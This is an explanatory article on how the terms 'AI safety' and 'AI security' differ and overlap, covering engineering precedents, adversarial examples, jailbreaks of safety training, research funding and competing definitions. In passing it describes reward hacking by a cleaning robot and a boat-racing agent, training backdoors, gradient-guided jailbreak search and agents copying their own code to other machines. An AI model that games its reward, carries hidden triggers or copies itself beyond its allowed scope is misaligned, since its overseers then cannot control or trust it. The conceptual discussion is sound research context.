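# "AI safety" and "AI security": what the two terms mean, how they are confused, and what the choice between them signals

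## What is the difference between safety and security?

"AI safety" and "AI security" are names for work on the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Some researchers, companies and governments treat them as separate subjects, some treat them as the same subject, and some treat one as part of the other. The disagreement matters in practice because the terms appear in laws, research budgets and the names of government institutes, including a British one that replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025.

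Both words are older than AI. Engineers who build railways, reactors and aircraft use "safety" for protection against harm that nobody intended, such as a cracked axle, a programming mistake or a tired operator's slip. They use "security" for protection against people who deliberately attack, steal or sabotage. Such an attacker, called an adversary, looks for a system's weaknesses and adapts to its defences. A saboteur might study a railway's timetable to choose the worst moment to make a brake fail, whereas nobody chooses when a worn brake fails.

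Security deals with harm that someone intends, while safety covers unintended harm, even when it results from a deliberate act. In *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, Schön (2010) sorted the faults that bring down computer systems by cause, intention, time of origin, location and duration. He thought eight of the 48 possible combinations mattered. Three are physical: manufacturing defects, components that break in service, and outside interference such as radiation. Two, bugs and operating errors, are caused by people who meant no harm, even if they acted deliberately. An operator who knowingly skips a check to save time therefore creates a safety problem. The remaining three are hostile and fall under security: a trapdoor that a developer plants in the code, a virus, and an intrusion from outside.

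### A checksum and a forger

Engineers use separate words for safety and security partly because a defence that works very well against accidents can be worthless against an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains this with Alice and Bob, the stock characters of cryptography. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives. If his result differs from Alice's number, he knows that the line has garbled something.

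Suppose the message is 4 7 1, and the rule is to add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. The sum is 12, so Alice sends 4 7 1 with the checksum 2. Noise turns the 7 into a 9. Bob adds 4, 9 and 1, gets 14, and throws the message away because the last digit, 4, doesn't match the checksum. Real systems use the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which misses far fewer errors, but Bob's procedure is the same.

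Now suppose Eve can alter messages on the line, and she wants Bob to read 9 7 1. The rule is public, so she adds the digits, gets 17, and sends 9 7 1 with the checksum 7. Bob's check passes. A better checksum would not help him, because Eve can compute that one too. Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but without the key she cannot compute the code for the altered version.

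Schön had made the same argument about trains. Several French rail systems, including signalling on the high-speed TGV, use a "coded processor" that attaches a signature to every value it handles. The probability that a random error goes undetected is roughly one divided by the code's key, which is a number of 32 or 48 bits, so the odds are between one in a few billion and one in a few hundred trillion. But the signature of a given variable stays the same from one cycle to the next, so an attacker could copy it from a genuine value and attach it to a false one. Microprocessors do not do this by accident, and the designers had not included it among the faults to guard against. For messages sent over open radio links, Schön's remedy was a keyed authentication code. He described such codes as an extension of error-detecting codes, so the two techniques are related, though one cannot replace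 the other.

He also gave an example of a real attack. In January 2008, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź derailed a tram and injured 12 people. Drivers there set the track switches from the cab by infrared signal. The boy had got into the tram depot, taken objects and documents that helped him, and built a switch controller from a television remote control.

### One input in a million

The difference also affects how likely a failure is. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that happens by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger.

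Take a program that accepts a billion different inputs, of which 1,000 make it fail. That is one in a million. If people use the program ten million times and their inputs fall at random, the expected number of failures is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

An attacker who knows one of the 1,000 bad inputs can cause a failure on the first try. He can then reuse that input as often as he likes, or publish it.

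Suppose the developers find and repair half of the bad inputs. The expected number of accidents falls from ten to five, which users will notice. The attacker may find that his input no longer works, but if he had collected ten bad inputs at random, the chance that the repair caught all ten is only about one in a thousand. Even an attacker who knows none of them can search for one by trying random inputs. At 1,000 tries a second, this takes about 17 minutes on average before the repair and about 33 minutes after it.

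The developers could go further and repair 999 of the 1,000. Ten million uses would then produce an expected 0.01 failures. For most products, that would count as solving the problem. The same random search would find the remaining one in about twelve days.

This is why safety work tends to estimate probabilities and security work tends to assume the worst case. A safety engineer usually tries to minimise the *average* loss over the inputs that turn up in ordinary use, while a security engineer tries to minimise the *maximum* loss over every input an adversary could choose. Qi and colleagues describe this as a minimax game, in which the defender tries to minimise the loss that the attacker tries to maximise. In the example, each repair lowers the average loss, but the maximum stays the same until the last bad input is gone. Security researchers judge defences harshly for the same reason,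 and a single successful attack can lead them to reject a proposed defence, however many others it stopped.

No system would pass a test that covered every input an adversary could choose, so security engineers limit the test with a threat model. This is a description of who or what might cause harm, by what means, and what the engineers are trying to protect.

Backup equipment has the same problem. Say a plant has three emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion attempts. *Safety Versus Security*, a paper by Clements and StJohn-Green written for the nuclear industry, gives the example of an intruder who makes all the redundant pumps fail at the same moment. Those failures are not independent, so multiplying the three probabilities does not give the chance that they happen together.

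The split between averages and worst cases is only a tendency in both professions. Nuclear safety engineers also run deterministic analyses, which trace the chain of events from an initial fault to an accident and ask what would interrupt it. Clements and StJohn-Green note that these usually leave out malicious action too. Security specialists also consider likelihood. The International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines security risk by likelihood and consequences, but adds that the likelihoods are very unlikely to be quantifiable because they depend on human decisions rather than random processes. For example, an engineer can count how often valves stick, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a competent saboteur will target a particular plant.

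Worst-case thinking is not always more prudent, either. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation preoccupied with strong adversaries may neglect cheap measures that would prevent accidents, because a determined attacker can get round them. Alice's checksum does nothing against Eve, for example, but it is still worth keeping on a noisy line because it detects accidental errors.

### Reactors and aircraft

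The nuclear power field separates the two terms most formally. The IAEA defines nuclear safety as achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, so as to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts involving nuclear or other radioactive material, or the places that handle it. A reactor overheating because of a stuck valve is a safety problem, and the theft of plutonium is a security problem.

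Guidance on safety and guidance on security developed separately. The IAEA's security guidance started in 1975 with advice to states on the physical protection of nuclear material, while several safety programmes were developing their own vocabularies. The agency published a glossary of safety terms in 2007 and its first glossary covering both safety and security in 2022.

The two fields also differ in how freely their practitioners can share information with each other. Qi and colleagues report that when American officials considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, safety technology was often easier to share, because sharing security methods could expose the weak points of America's own systems. An accident report does more good the more people read it, which isn't true of a detailed account of how to get past the guards at a working plant.

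Aviation treats safety and security separately. Safety rules cover how airlines maintain aircraft and which procedures crews follow. Security covers passenger and cargo screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers on board. Qi and colleagues observe that the two systems involve different expertise, resources and people.

Rules for safety do not necessarily cover security, or the reverse. American makers of medical devices already worked under risk-management rules for safety when their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. Qi and colleagues read this as evidence that risk assessments leave out security unless someone explicitly asks for it. The pump example suggests how this can happen, because an assessment can cover every random failure without considering an intruder.

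### Where engineers draw the line

The distinction so far has been between accident and attack, but many engineers separate safety from security by the direction of harm. Clements and StJohn-Green quote a popular formula in which safety means "the system must not harm the world" and security means "the world must not harm the system". The two distinctions often give the same answer, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing, but they give different answers in half of the possible cases.

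| | Nobody meant harm | Somebody meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The system harms people around it** | A reactor overheats after a valve sticks | A boy derails a tram with a home-made remote control |
| **Something outside harms the system** | A flood knocks out a telephone exchange | A thief copies a firm's customer records |

The reactor is clearly a safety matter, and the customer records are clearly a security matter. The tram is a security failure if we classify by intent, but a safety failure if we classify by direction, because passengers were injured. The flood is a safety matter by intent, because nobody intended the harm, but a security matter by direction.

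Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, tried to clarify the terms "safety" and "security" for people who protect critical infrastructure. They reviewed the existing definitions and built a framework that makes the hidden differences between them explicit. When they applied it to the definitions used in the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, they found inconsistencies and overlaps between sectors. An electrical engineer and a network engineer can therefore agree that a substation needs more "security" but mean different things by it.

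The IAEA has official definitions of both terms but says "there is not an exact distinction between the general terms safety and security". It ties security to intentional acts. It says safety deals with harmful consequences from radiation "whatever the cause", and one of its basic safety texts lists malicious acts among the incidents that safety measures should prevent. On that reading the two terms overlap, because sabotage that releases radiation falls under both.

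Nancy Leveson, who works on accidents in complex engineered systems, argues against separating safety from security. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) argues that people can define the terms however they choose, and that the useful question is which definition leads to the best protection. She proposes a single definition that covers both.

Clements and StJohn-Green advise caution about this sort of proposal. They grant that safety and security look like the same activity when viewed broadly enough, but they fear that if one department absorbs the other, one set of skills and habits will be lost. Security staff have to think like an adversary, follow what hackers around the world are doing, and sometimes change a system within hours or seconds while an attack is under way. Safety engineers generally assume that a system stays as its designers defined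 it unless it is changed in a controlled way. Clements and StJohn-Green want safety and security to be designed together, but by separate specialists.

These positions are closer than they sound. Leveson's claim is about the goal, and a family hurt in a train crash has little reason to care whether a bug or a hacker caused it. Clements and StJohn-Green are talking about methods, and the checksum and pump examples support them. One can consistently hold that there is one goal and that reaching it takes two kinds of expertise.

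In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) studied how people use these words and found that everyday usage only partly confirms the distinctions specialists make. They also found that people often use "safe" and "secure" in the comparative ("safer", "more secure"), which is evidence against reading either word as all or nothing.

### Three meanings of "security"

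"Safety" is vague mostly at its edges. "Security" has several well-established meanings, each with its own profession.

Computer specialists who talk about security usually mean **information security**, which is the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and computer systems. This means that only the right people can read the data, nobody tampers with it, and it is there when its owners need it. Information security is narrower than engineering security as a whole. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) suggests that if security meant only information and network security, there would be no clear place for locks and guards, the protection of supply chains, or defence against a con artist who talks an employee into giving up a password.

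**National security** means protecting a state and its citizens from serious threats. It is a wider and more political idea than security in engineering, and soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers work on it. It need not involve an attacker. The IAEA mentions energy, food and water security as parts of security in a general sense, and the French engineering encyclopaedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur defines "global security" broadly enough to include the economy and public health. A failed harvest can be a security problem in this sense, so the engineer's distinction between accident and attack no longer applies.

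**Protection of the public from criminals** is the everyday work of the police. It protects people rather than machines, and any machine involved may be working perfectly. A swindler who telephones pensioners, for example, uses the telephone network as a paying customer and does not breach it.

A single stolen file can involve information security, crime and national security. If a gang copies a bank's customer list, the bank has an information-security failure. If the gang then uses the list to defraud customers, the police have a crime to deal with. If a foreign intelligence service buys the list to find indebted officials it might recruit, the theft becomes a national security matter. The remedies differ and can conflict. Strong encryption protects the bank's data from thieves, but it also hides the gang's messages from the police. When someone announces a greater focus on "security" without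 saying which kind, it is therefore unclear whether the work calls for cryptographers, detectives or intelligence officers.

### Languages with one word for both

English is unusual in having two common words, "safety" and "security". Spiekermann observes that most languages do not separate them, and gives German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet* as examples. Danish *sikkerhed*, Russian *bezopasnost* and Chinese *ānquán* also cover both meanings.

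The usual solution is to add a qualifier. Chinese engineers write "functional *ānquán*" for the safety of control equipment, and "information *ānquán*" or "network *ānquán*" for the security of data and computers. This works until someone needs the general word. Clements and StJohn-Green describe a talk on nuclear security for senior managers of nuclear facilities, written in English and translated into Spanish. At the rehearsal, somebody noticed that *seguridad* alone could mean either safety or security. The managers came from nuclear engineering and safety, and might have thought the whole talk was about work they were already doing. Clements and StJohn-Green also imagine the same confusion in a budget meeting, where a request for new security money fails because *seguridad* already has funding.

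French adds to the confusion because neither *sécurité* nor *sûreté* consistently matches one English word. *Sécurité* can cover both ideas, so specialists sometimes write *sécurité-innocuité* (roughly, harmlessness) for safety and *sécurité-confidentialité* for security. The meaning of *sûreté* depends on the industry. In much of French industry it means protection against malice, and Bieder and Pettersen Gould use it that way in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, but *sûreté nucléaire* is nuclear safety. Schön advises engineers not to use *sûreté* without a qualifier. The English version of the glossary in Techniques de l'Ingénieur translates *sûreté* as "safety" but then explains it as protection against terrorism and other malicious acts.

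Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, thinks Chinese needs separate words for safety and security. He proposes keeping *ānquán* for safety and using *ānbǎo*, which Chinese speakers already know from the protection of embassies and officials, for security. He rejected *ānfáng* because it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Laws and national standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term beside them. He admits that the old usage is entrenched and that *ānbǎo* does not sound like a computing term.

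He bases his case for the change on what happens in technical reviews. In his example, the developers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified, but an attacker could still get past the signature check on software updates and alter how the car perceives the road. If the review papers call this an *ānquán* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and not for a threat model. The literal Chinese translation of "safety-security co-assurance", the joint assessment of both, is "*ānquán*-*ānquán* co-assurance".

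Diplomats have had the same difficulty. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, so negotiators in nuclear talks had to specify which they meant. Qi and colleagues expect the problem to recur with AI. American negotiators might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and intend it to include defence against attackers, which might surprise counterparts used to seeing safety and security kept apart in every earlier negotiation.

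## How did AI research come to have two overlapping vocabularies?

"AI safety" was originally the term of people who worried about what very capable machines might one day do. "AI security" came from computer security practitioners when they began attacking and defending machine learning, the kind of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from data. By 2023 each group was working on problems that the other considered its own.

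### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

In the mid-2000s, people who discussed the safety of AI mostly had superintelligence in mind, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. They asked how to give such a system goals that suit humans and how to keep it under control. Lin and colleagues point out that "safety" here meant protecting humanity from the machine, and that human attackers were not the main concern. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this tradition to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that the research had to come first.

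The term "AI safety" moved into mainstream machine learning in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It said that talk of superintelligent agents could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah's blog post announcing the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for practical engineering instead.

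The paper sets out five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a human about every object.
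- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned to clean in one kind of building and does something dangerous in another.

None of these problems involves an attacker. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues list security as a related problem and define it as the question of what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system. They list "abuse", the use of such systems to attack or harm people, as a separate problem. They support work on both and expect it to overlap with their own.

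The older meaning of "AI safety" survived. In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic counted publications and found a marked rise from 2015, but they considered value alignment, the problem of giving machines goals that match human values, the most important long-term topic. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defined AI safety as the field concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, but gave as its contents the five problems of the cleaning robot, which Amodei and colleagues had listed to get away from speculation about distant systems.

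### Attacks on learning systems

Security researchers approached machine learning with the categories they already had, asking whether an attacker could corrupt a system or get secrets out of it. Qi and colleagues cite work from 2014 on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them wrong. They also cite 2017 work on data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, and on membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. By 2021 researchers had shown how to extract training data itself. Lin and colleagues add model extraction, the theft of a proprietary model. In the vocabulary of information security, adversarial examples and poisoning damage integrity, while the other attacks damage confidentiality.

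Adversarial examples became the best-known of these attacks. In the standard version, the attacker starts with an input *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly and looks for a small change *δ* such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ no greater than some limit ε.

A toy classifier shows why a tiny change to an image can be enough to make a model misclassify it. Suppose the classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one photograph scores 20. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by one step of brightness, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. An attacker who knows the weights can also move each pixel by one step, but always in the direction that lowers the score. The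 score then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, to −80, and the classifier no longer labels the photograph "stop sign".

Both changes are the same size, and a person looking at the photograph would probably notice neither. Modern neural networks are far more complicated than Alice's checksum, but they can have the same weakness.

### Safety takes in the attackers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) put much of this security work inside safety. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which used the cleaning robot example. The 2021 paper defined machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. This definition covers both accidental and deliberate harm.

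All four parts of their roadmap involve adversaries. "Robustness" covers adversarial examples as well as freak events. "Monitoring" covers detecting malicious users and backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants during training. In one of their examples, a face-recognition system guarding a building works normally until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then it lets that person in. "Systemic safety" includes using machine learning to repair insecure code and detect cyberattacks.

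The fourth part, "alignment", gives their most interesting reason for combining the subjects. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do, so they may train a second model to score its behaviour and then train the system to get high scores. If the scoring model mistakenly gives high scores to bad behaviour, training pushes the system to find those mistakes, much as an attacker searches for inputs that fool a classifier. In a boat-racing game, for example, one program earned a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that scoring models need adversarial robustness even when no human is attacking them.

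This is a good argument for sharing methods, since reward hacking was already on the 2016 list of accidents and resembles an attack. They give different reasons for including ordinary cybersecurity. An intruder could take over an autonomous machine through its conventional software, and a model too dangerous to spread has to run on computers that thieves can't get into. These reasons show that safety depends on security, but not that the two are one field.

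*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two roadmaps and describes the 2021 one as wider because it includes monitoring and the system's surroundings. But Qi and colleagues recount that a 2021 workshop on security and safety at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, still treated the two as the concerns of different communities and called for those communities to collaborate.

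### Two other maps in 2023

Thacker's *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023), written from the security side, reversed the hierarchy by using "AI security" as the overarching term and placing alignment and safety beneath it. He defined alignment as the work meant to "prevent AI from killing us", and safety as the work of stopping a model from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for a bomb. He also proposed three new subcategories for the work most familiar to security specialists: protecting applications built on AI, protecting models from theft and poisoning, and fixing the software projects used to deploy them.

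His reasons were practical, since someone looking for a job or an online community in "AI security" could not tell what the label meant. But his scheme keeps some of the ambiguity, because "security" names both the whole field and three of its parts.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wanted to keep alignment, safety and security separate. She wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a security firm, and took her definitions from safety engineering. On her account, alignment is a kind of system requirement, a description of what people want the system to do. Safety concerns the harm the system could cause, including when it does exactly what they want. A delivery robot that takes the fastest route, as its owner asked, meets its requirement and may still run into a pedestrian. Khlaaf feared that developers who equate safety with alignment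 would consider their job finished once the system did as intended.

Khlaaf separated safety from security by the direction of harm, as many engineers do, and this led her to object to some borrowed vocabulary. In computer security, a "red team" stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers were using the term for probing whether a language model would produce harmful text. Khlaaf considered that safety testing and thought "boundary or stress testing" was a better name. Thacker also described AI red teaming as a test of safety, but he didn't mind the name.

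Her separation allows some overlap, since she counted a threat as one type of hazard and suggested that threat modelling could take place within a larger safety assessment. An attack on a self-driving car's software would then call for a security analysis whose results feed into the safety case. In practice, this is close to the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who also included security work in a larger safety effort. The bigger disagreement is over alignment, which they treat as one of the four parts of safety and Khlaaf says should not count as part of it.

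### Jailbreaks turn safety training into a target

Khlaaf complained that red-teaming exercises did not measure how well a language model could resist an adversary. Security researchers were soon measuring just that.

Developers had mainly been training language models on examples of good answers and using human feedback to steer them towards the answers people preferred. Some also filtered the models' inputs and outputs. These measures were meant to reduce toxic, biased or dangerous output, and Qi and colleagues judge that they did reduce accidental harm. In everyday use, a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests usually refused them.

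In 2023, several research teams showed that users could get around the training with jailbreaks, and some used a method descended from the image attacks. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate how changes in the input affect the output, and use the result to search for wording that produces a forbidden answer. The filters had similar weaknesses. People had provoked chatbots before, as in 2016, when Microsoft's Tay went wrong after users fed it provocative messages, some merely for amusement. But now specialists were treating a model's refusals as a defence and systematically trying to break it.

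Security researchers judged the refusals by the worst case, so a single reliable way to bypass them counted as a failure. Some critics replied that the attacks hardly mattered, because a jailbroken model's advice on making a bomb was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues answered that the refusal mechanism was worth testing anyway, because later models would have more dangerous knowledge.

They also warned against dismissing safety training just because attackers can beat it. Work on image classifiers in 2019 had found that a defence attackers had already bypassed could still make a model much better at handling ordinary corruption of its inputs, which made it useful for safety despite being poor security. After the jailbreaks, though, security researchers were testing something called "safety training", which made it much harder to assign a given experiment to one field. Whether a jailbreak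 itself is a safety or a security failure is a separate argument.

### How funders drew the line

Two American agencies paid for different sides of this work. The first was DARPA, which funds research for the military. In February 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against attacks on machine learning. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked against the attacks they were designed to stop but failed against others, so DARPA wanted broader defences and a theory of what makes a system defensible.

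Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes DARPA as saying that the field had become "increasingly pessimistic", because defences looked harder to develop than new attacks. One GARD award, of $3.1 million, went to a University of Maryland team whose aims included mathematical proof that certain attacks could not succeed, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. DARPA (2021) released datasets and testing tools from the programme for anyone who wanted to evaluate such defences.

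All of this is security work by the engineer's definition, yet DARPA called the problem an "acute safety challenge" in 2019 and a "safety challenge" in 2021. The word "safety" makes sense if the choice of term depends on the direction of harm, because the deceived car endangers the people around it.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly supports university research, used "safety" more narrowly. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its rules excluded research on securing these systems against adversaries as "not in scope". A team could apply for funding to teach cars to recognise stop signs under snow, but not to protect the cars from doctored stop signs.

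The exclusion is striking because the call resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The two open with nearly the same sentence, about systems that are growing rapidly, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. Both include robustness to extreme events and better monitoring among their goals. The NSF programme kept those parts of the 2021 agenda but left out the problem of attackers.

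This boundary applied to one programme, and NSF funded security research under other headings. CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes an NSF award for finding and countering attacks on the learning process of autonomous vehicles. Not everyone noticed the boundary. NSF announced the programme's first $10.9 million in awards as support for "safe and resilient" systems, but ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the 11 winning projects aimed to create "secure" ones.

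### How separate are the communities?

Qi and colleagues say that AI safety and AI security developed "somewhat separately", and the funding rules fit that description. No study seems to have measured the separation directly, for example by counting how often safety researchers cite security papers or write papers with security researchers. The published measurements are of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that studies fairness, accountability and the present social effects of AI.

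Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

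The divide is real but incomplete. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the links between the communities depend on a few well-connected people, with the top 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of that dependence has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

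A more basic limitation is that the study cannot detect a gap between safety and security researchers. It includes the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning among its venues for safety and ethics, and it describes AI security as a related field that adapts safety's concerns to present-day systems.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to rate how seriously 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers dealt with the other field. By their measure, 95.4% did not engage with it in any depth, and about 60% of the safety papers and 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned it. The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. When the researchers first compared the model's ratings with their own, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration of the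 two fields' ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later figures are not an independent check.

Attacks are a safety topic in this study. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to adversaries, but this topic appeared in none of the 59 papers that did most to connect safety with ethics.

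*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same pair, comes closest to showing how much security work is done under the name of safety. It examined 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches completed in November 2023. Attacks and defences formed one of four distinct clusters of terms that occurred together. Among eight types of risk, adversarial attacks were the sixth most common, and noise and unusual data were the most common. The search terms probably influenced these results. The database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", but did not accept "secur" as an alternative, so it could easily include papers on adversarial robustness but might miss papers on stealing models.

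Surveys of AI security can likewise miss research on safety. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) draws its evidence from papers cited in 37 overviews of AI security, and acknowledges that this may leave out work on safety and alignment. Outside AI, *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) found that engineering papers mentioning both subjects were becoming more common but were still far outnumbered by papers on just one. Counting papers by topic doesn't show whether safety and security researchers read each other's work.

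A direct measurement for AI would first require sorting papers into safety and security, and the result would depend heavily on whose definitions were used. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, for example, could count as a safety paper, a security paper or one that connects the two fields.

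## What definitions have been proposed, and where do they disagree?

Most proposed definitions of AI safety and AI security classify easy cases the same way. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because of a software bug is a safety failure, and the theft of a model is a security failure. The definitions differ on a scammer who uses a chatbot to write to his victims, and on an employee who accidentally leaves confidential model files on a public server.

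### Dividing by intent

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intended. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. They define security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

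On this account, a security problem requires an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model trained on its patients' scans. The scans are the asset, and a blackmailer who wants them is the adversary. The vulnerability is that the model reproduces pieces of its training data if someone asks in the right way.

A safety problem does not require an adversary. Lin and colleagues call it a safety issue if a hospital's model misreads an X-ray because of a flaw in the image, and a security issue if someone has tampered with the training data to skew the diagnoses. They also put the most extreme dangers under safety, including a future system with superhuman abilities that pursues the wrong aims.

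They use "misuse" for both safety and security problems, which can confuse readers. Their safety example is a user who relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice, and their security example is an attacker who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code. The first sense is common in product safety, and Zhao includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in his definition of safety, which would cover someone who stands on an office chair to change a light bulb. In debates about AI policy, "misuse" usually means that a person sets out to do harm.

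AI safety once excluded deliberate misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined threats to digital, physical and political security, and contrasted its topic with that of the AI safety literature, which it described as focused on unintended harm. Lin and colleagues want to keep roughly that boundary.

### Dividing by direction

Qi and colleagues compare safety and security on four dimensions: what people want to protect, what threatens it, how they frame the problem, and how governance and liability work. The first matters most for the definitions. Like many engineers, they distinguish the two terms by the direction of harm, but they limit security to protecting the system from malicious outsiders. The second and third describe habits that tend to go with each goal, such as planning for accidents in safety and for the worst an attacker could do in security.

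Under Qi and colleagues' definitions, both words can apply to one event. If a saboteur corrupts the training data of a hospital's model, the damage to the model is a security failure. If the model then misses a tumour, the harm to the patient is a safety failure. They therefore say that security is often a precondition for safety.

The fourth dimension shows why a label could matter in court. If a company releases a model without any guardrails and someone gets hurt, an American court could hold the company liable. If the company followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails, the court might decide that the user's attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unclear, but a company may still have a reason to call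 an incident a security failure.

*For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, proposes a simpler distinction, in which safety protects humans from AI and security protects AI from malicious humans. Yet the post's examples of security include stopping autonomous agents from copying their own code to other computers, which an agent might do without any malicious human involved. Most of these definitions assume that the attacker is a person, so they have no obvious place for a system that attacks the computers it runs on.

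### Broad safety, narrow security

The broadest official definition of "safety" is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a report that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its glossary defines a safe AI system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and a secure system as one "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code.

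Neither idea was new in 2026. Lin and colleagues quote the same definition of security from the report's January 2025 edition, along with a statement that safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". They cite the report as an example of the broad usage they want to narrow.

Other entries in the 2026 glossary treat more of the work of stopping attackers as part of safety. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system act harmfully, so resisting jailbreaks is part of behaving safely. They also treat security as one way to keep a system safe, describing poor cybersecurity as a "risk factor" because it could make it easier for malicious people to obtain a model and misuse it.

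The glossary's definition of safety is still narrower than the report's scope. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last group includes effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. If a translation program puts translators out of work without being misused or malfunctioning, the job losses belong in a report on AI safety, but they do not make the program unsafe by the glossary's definition.

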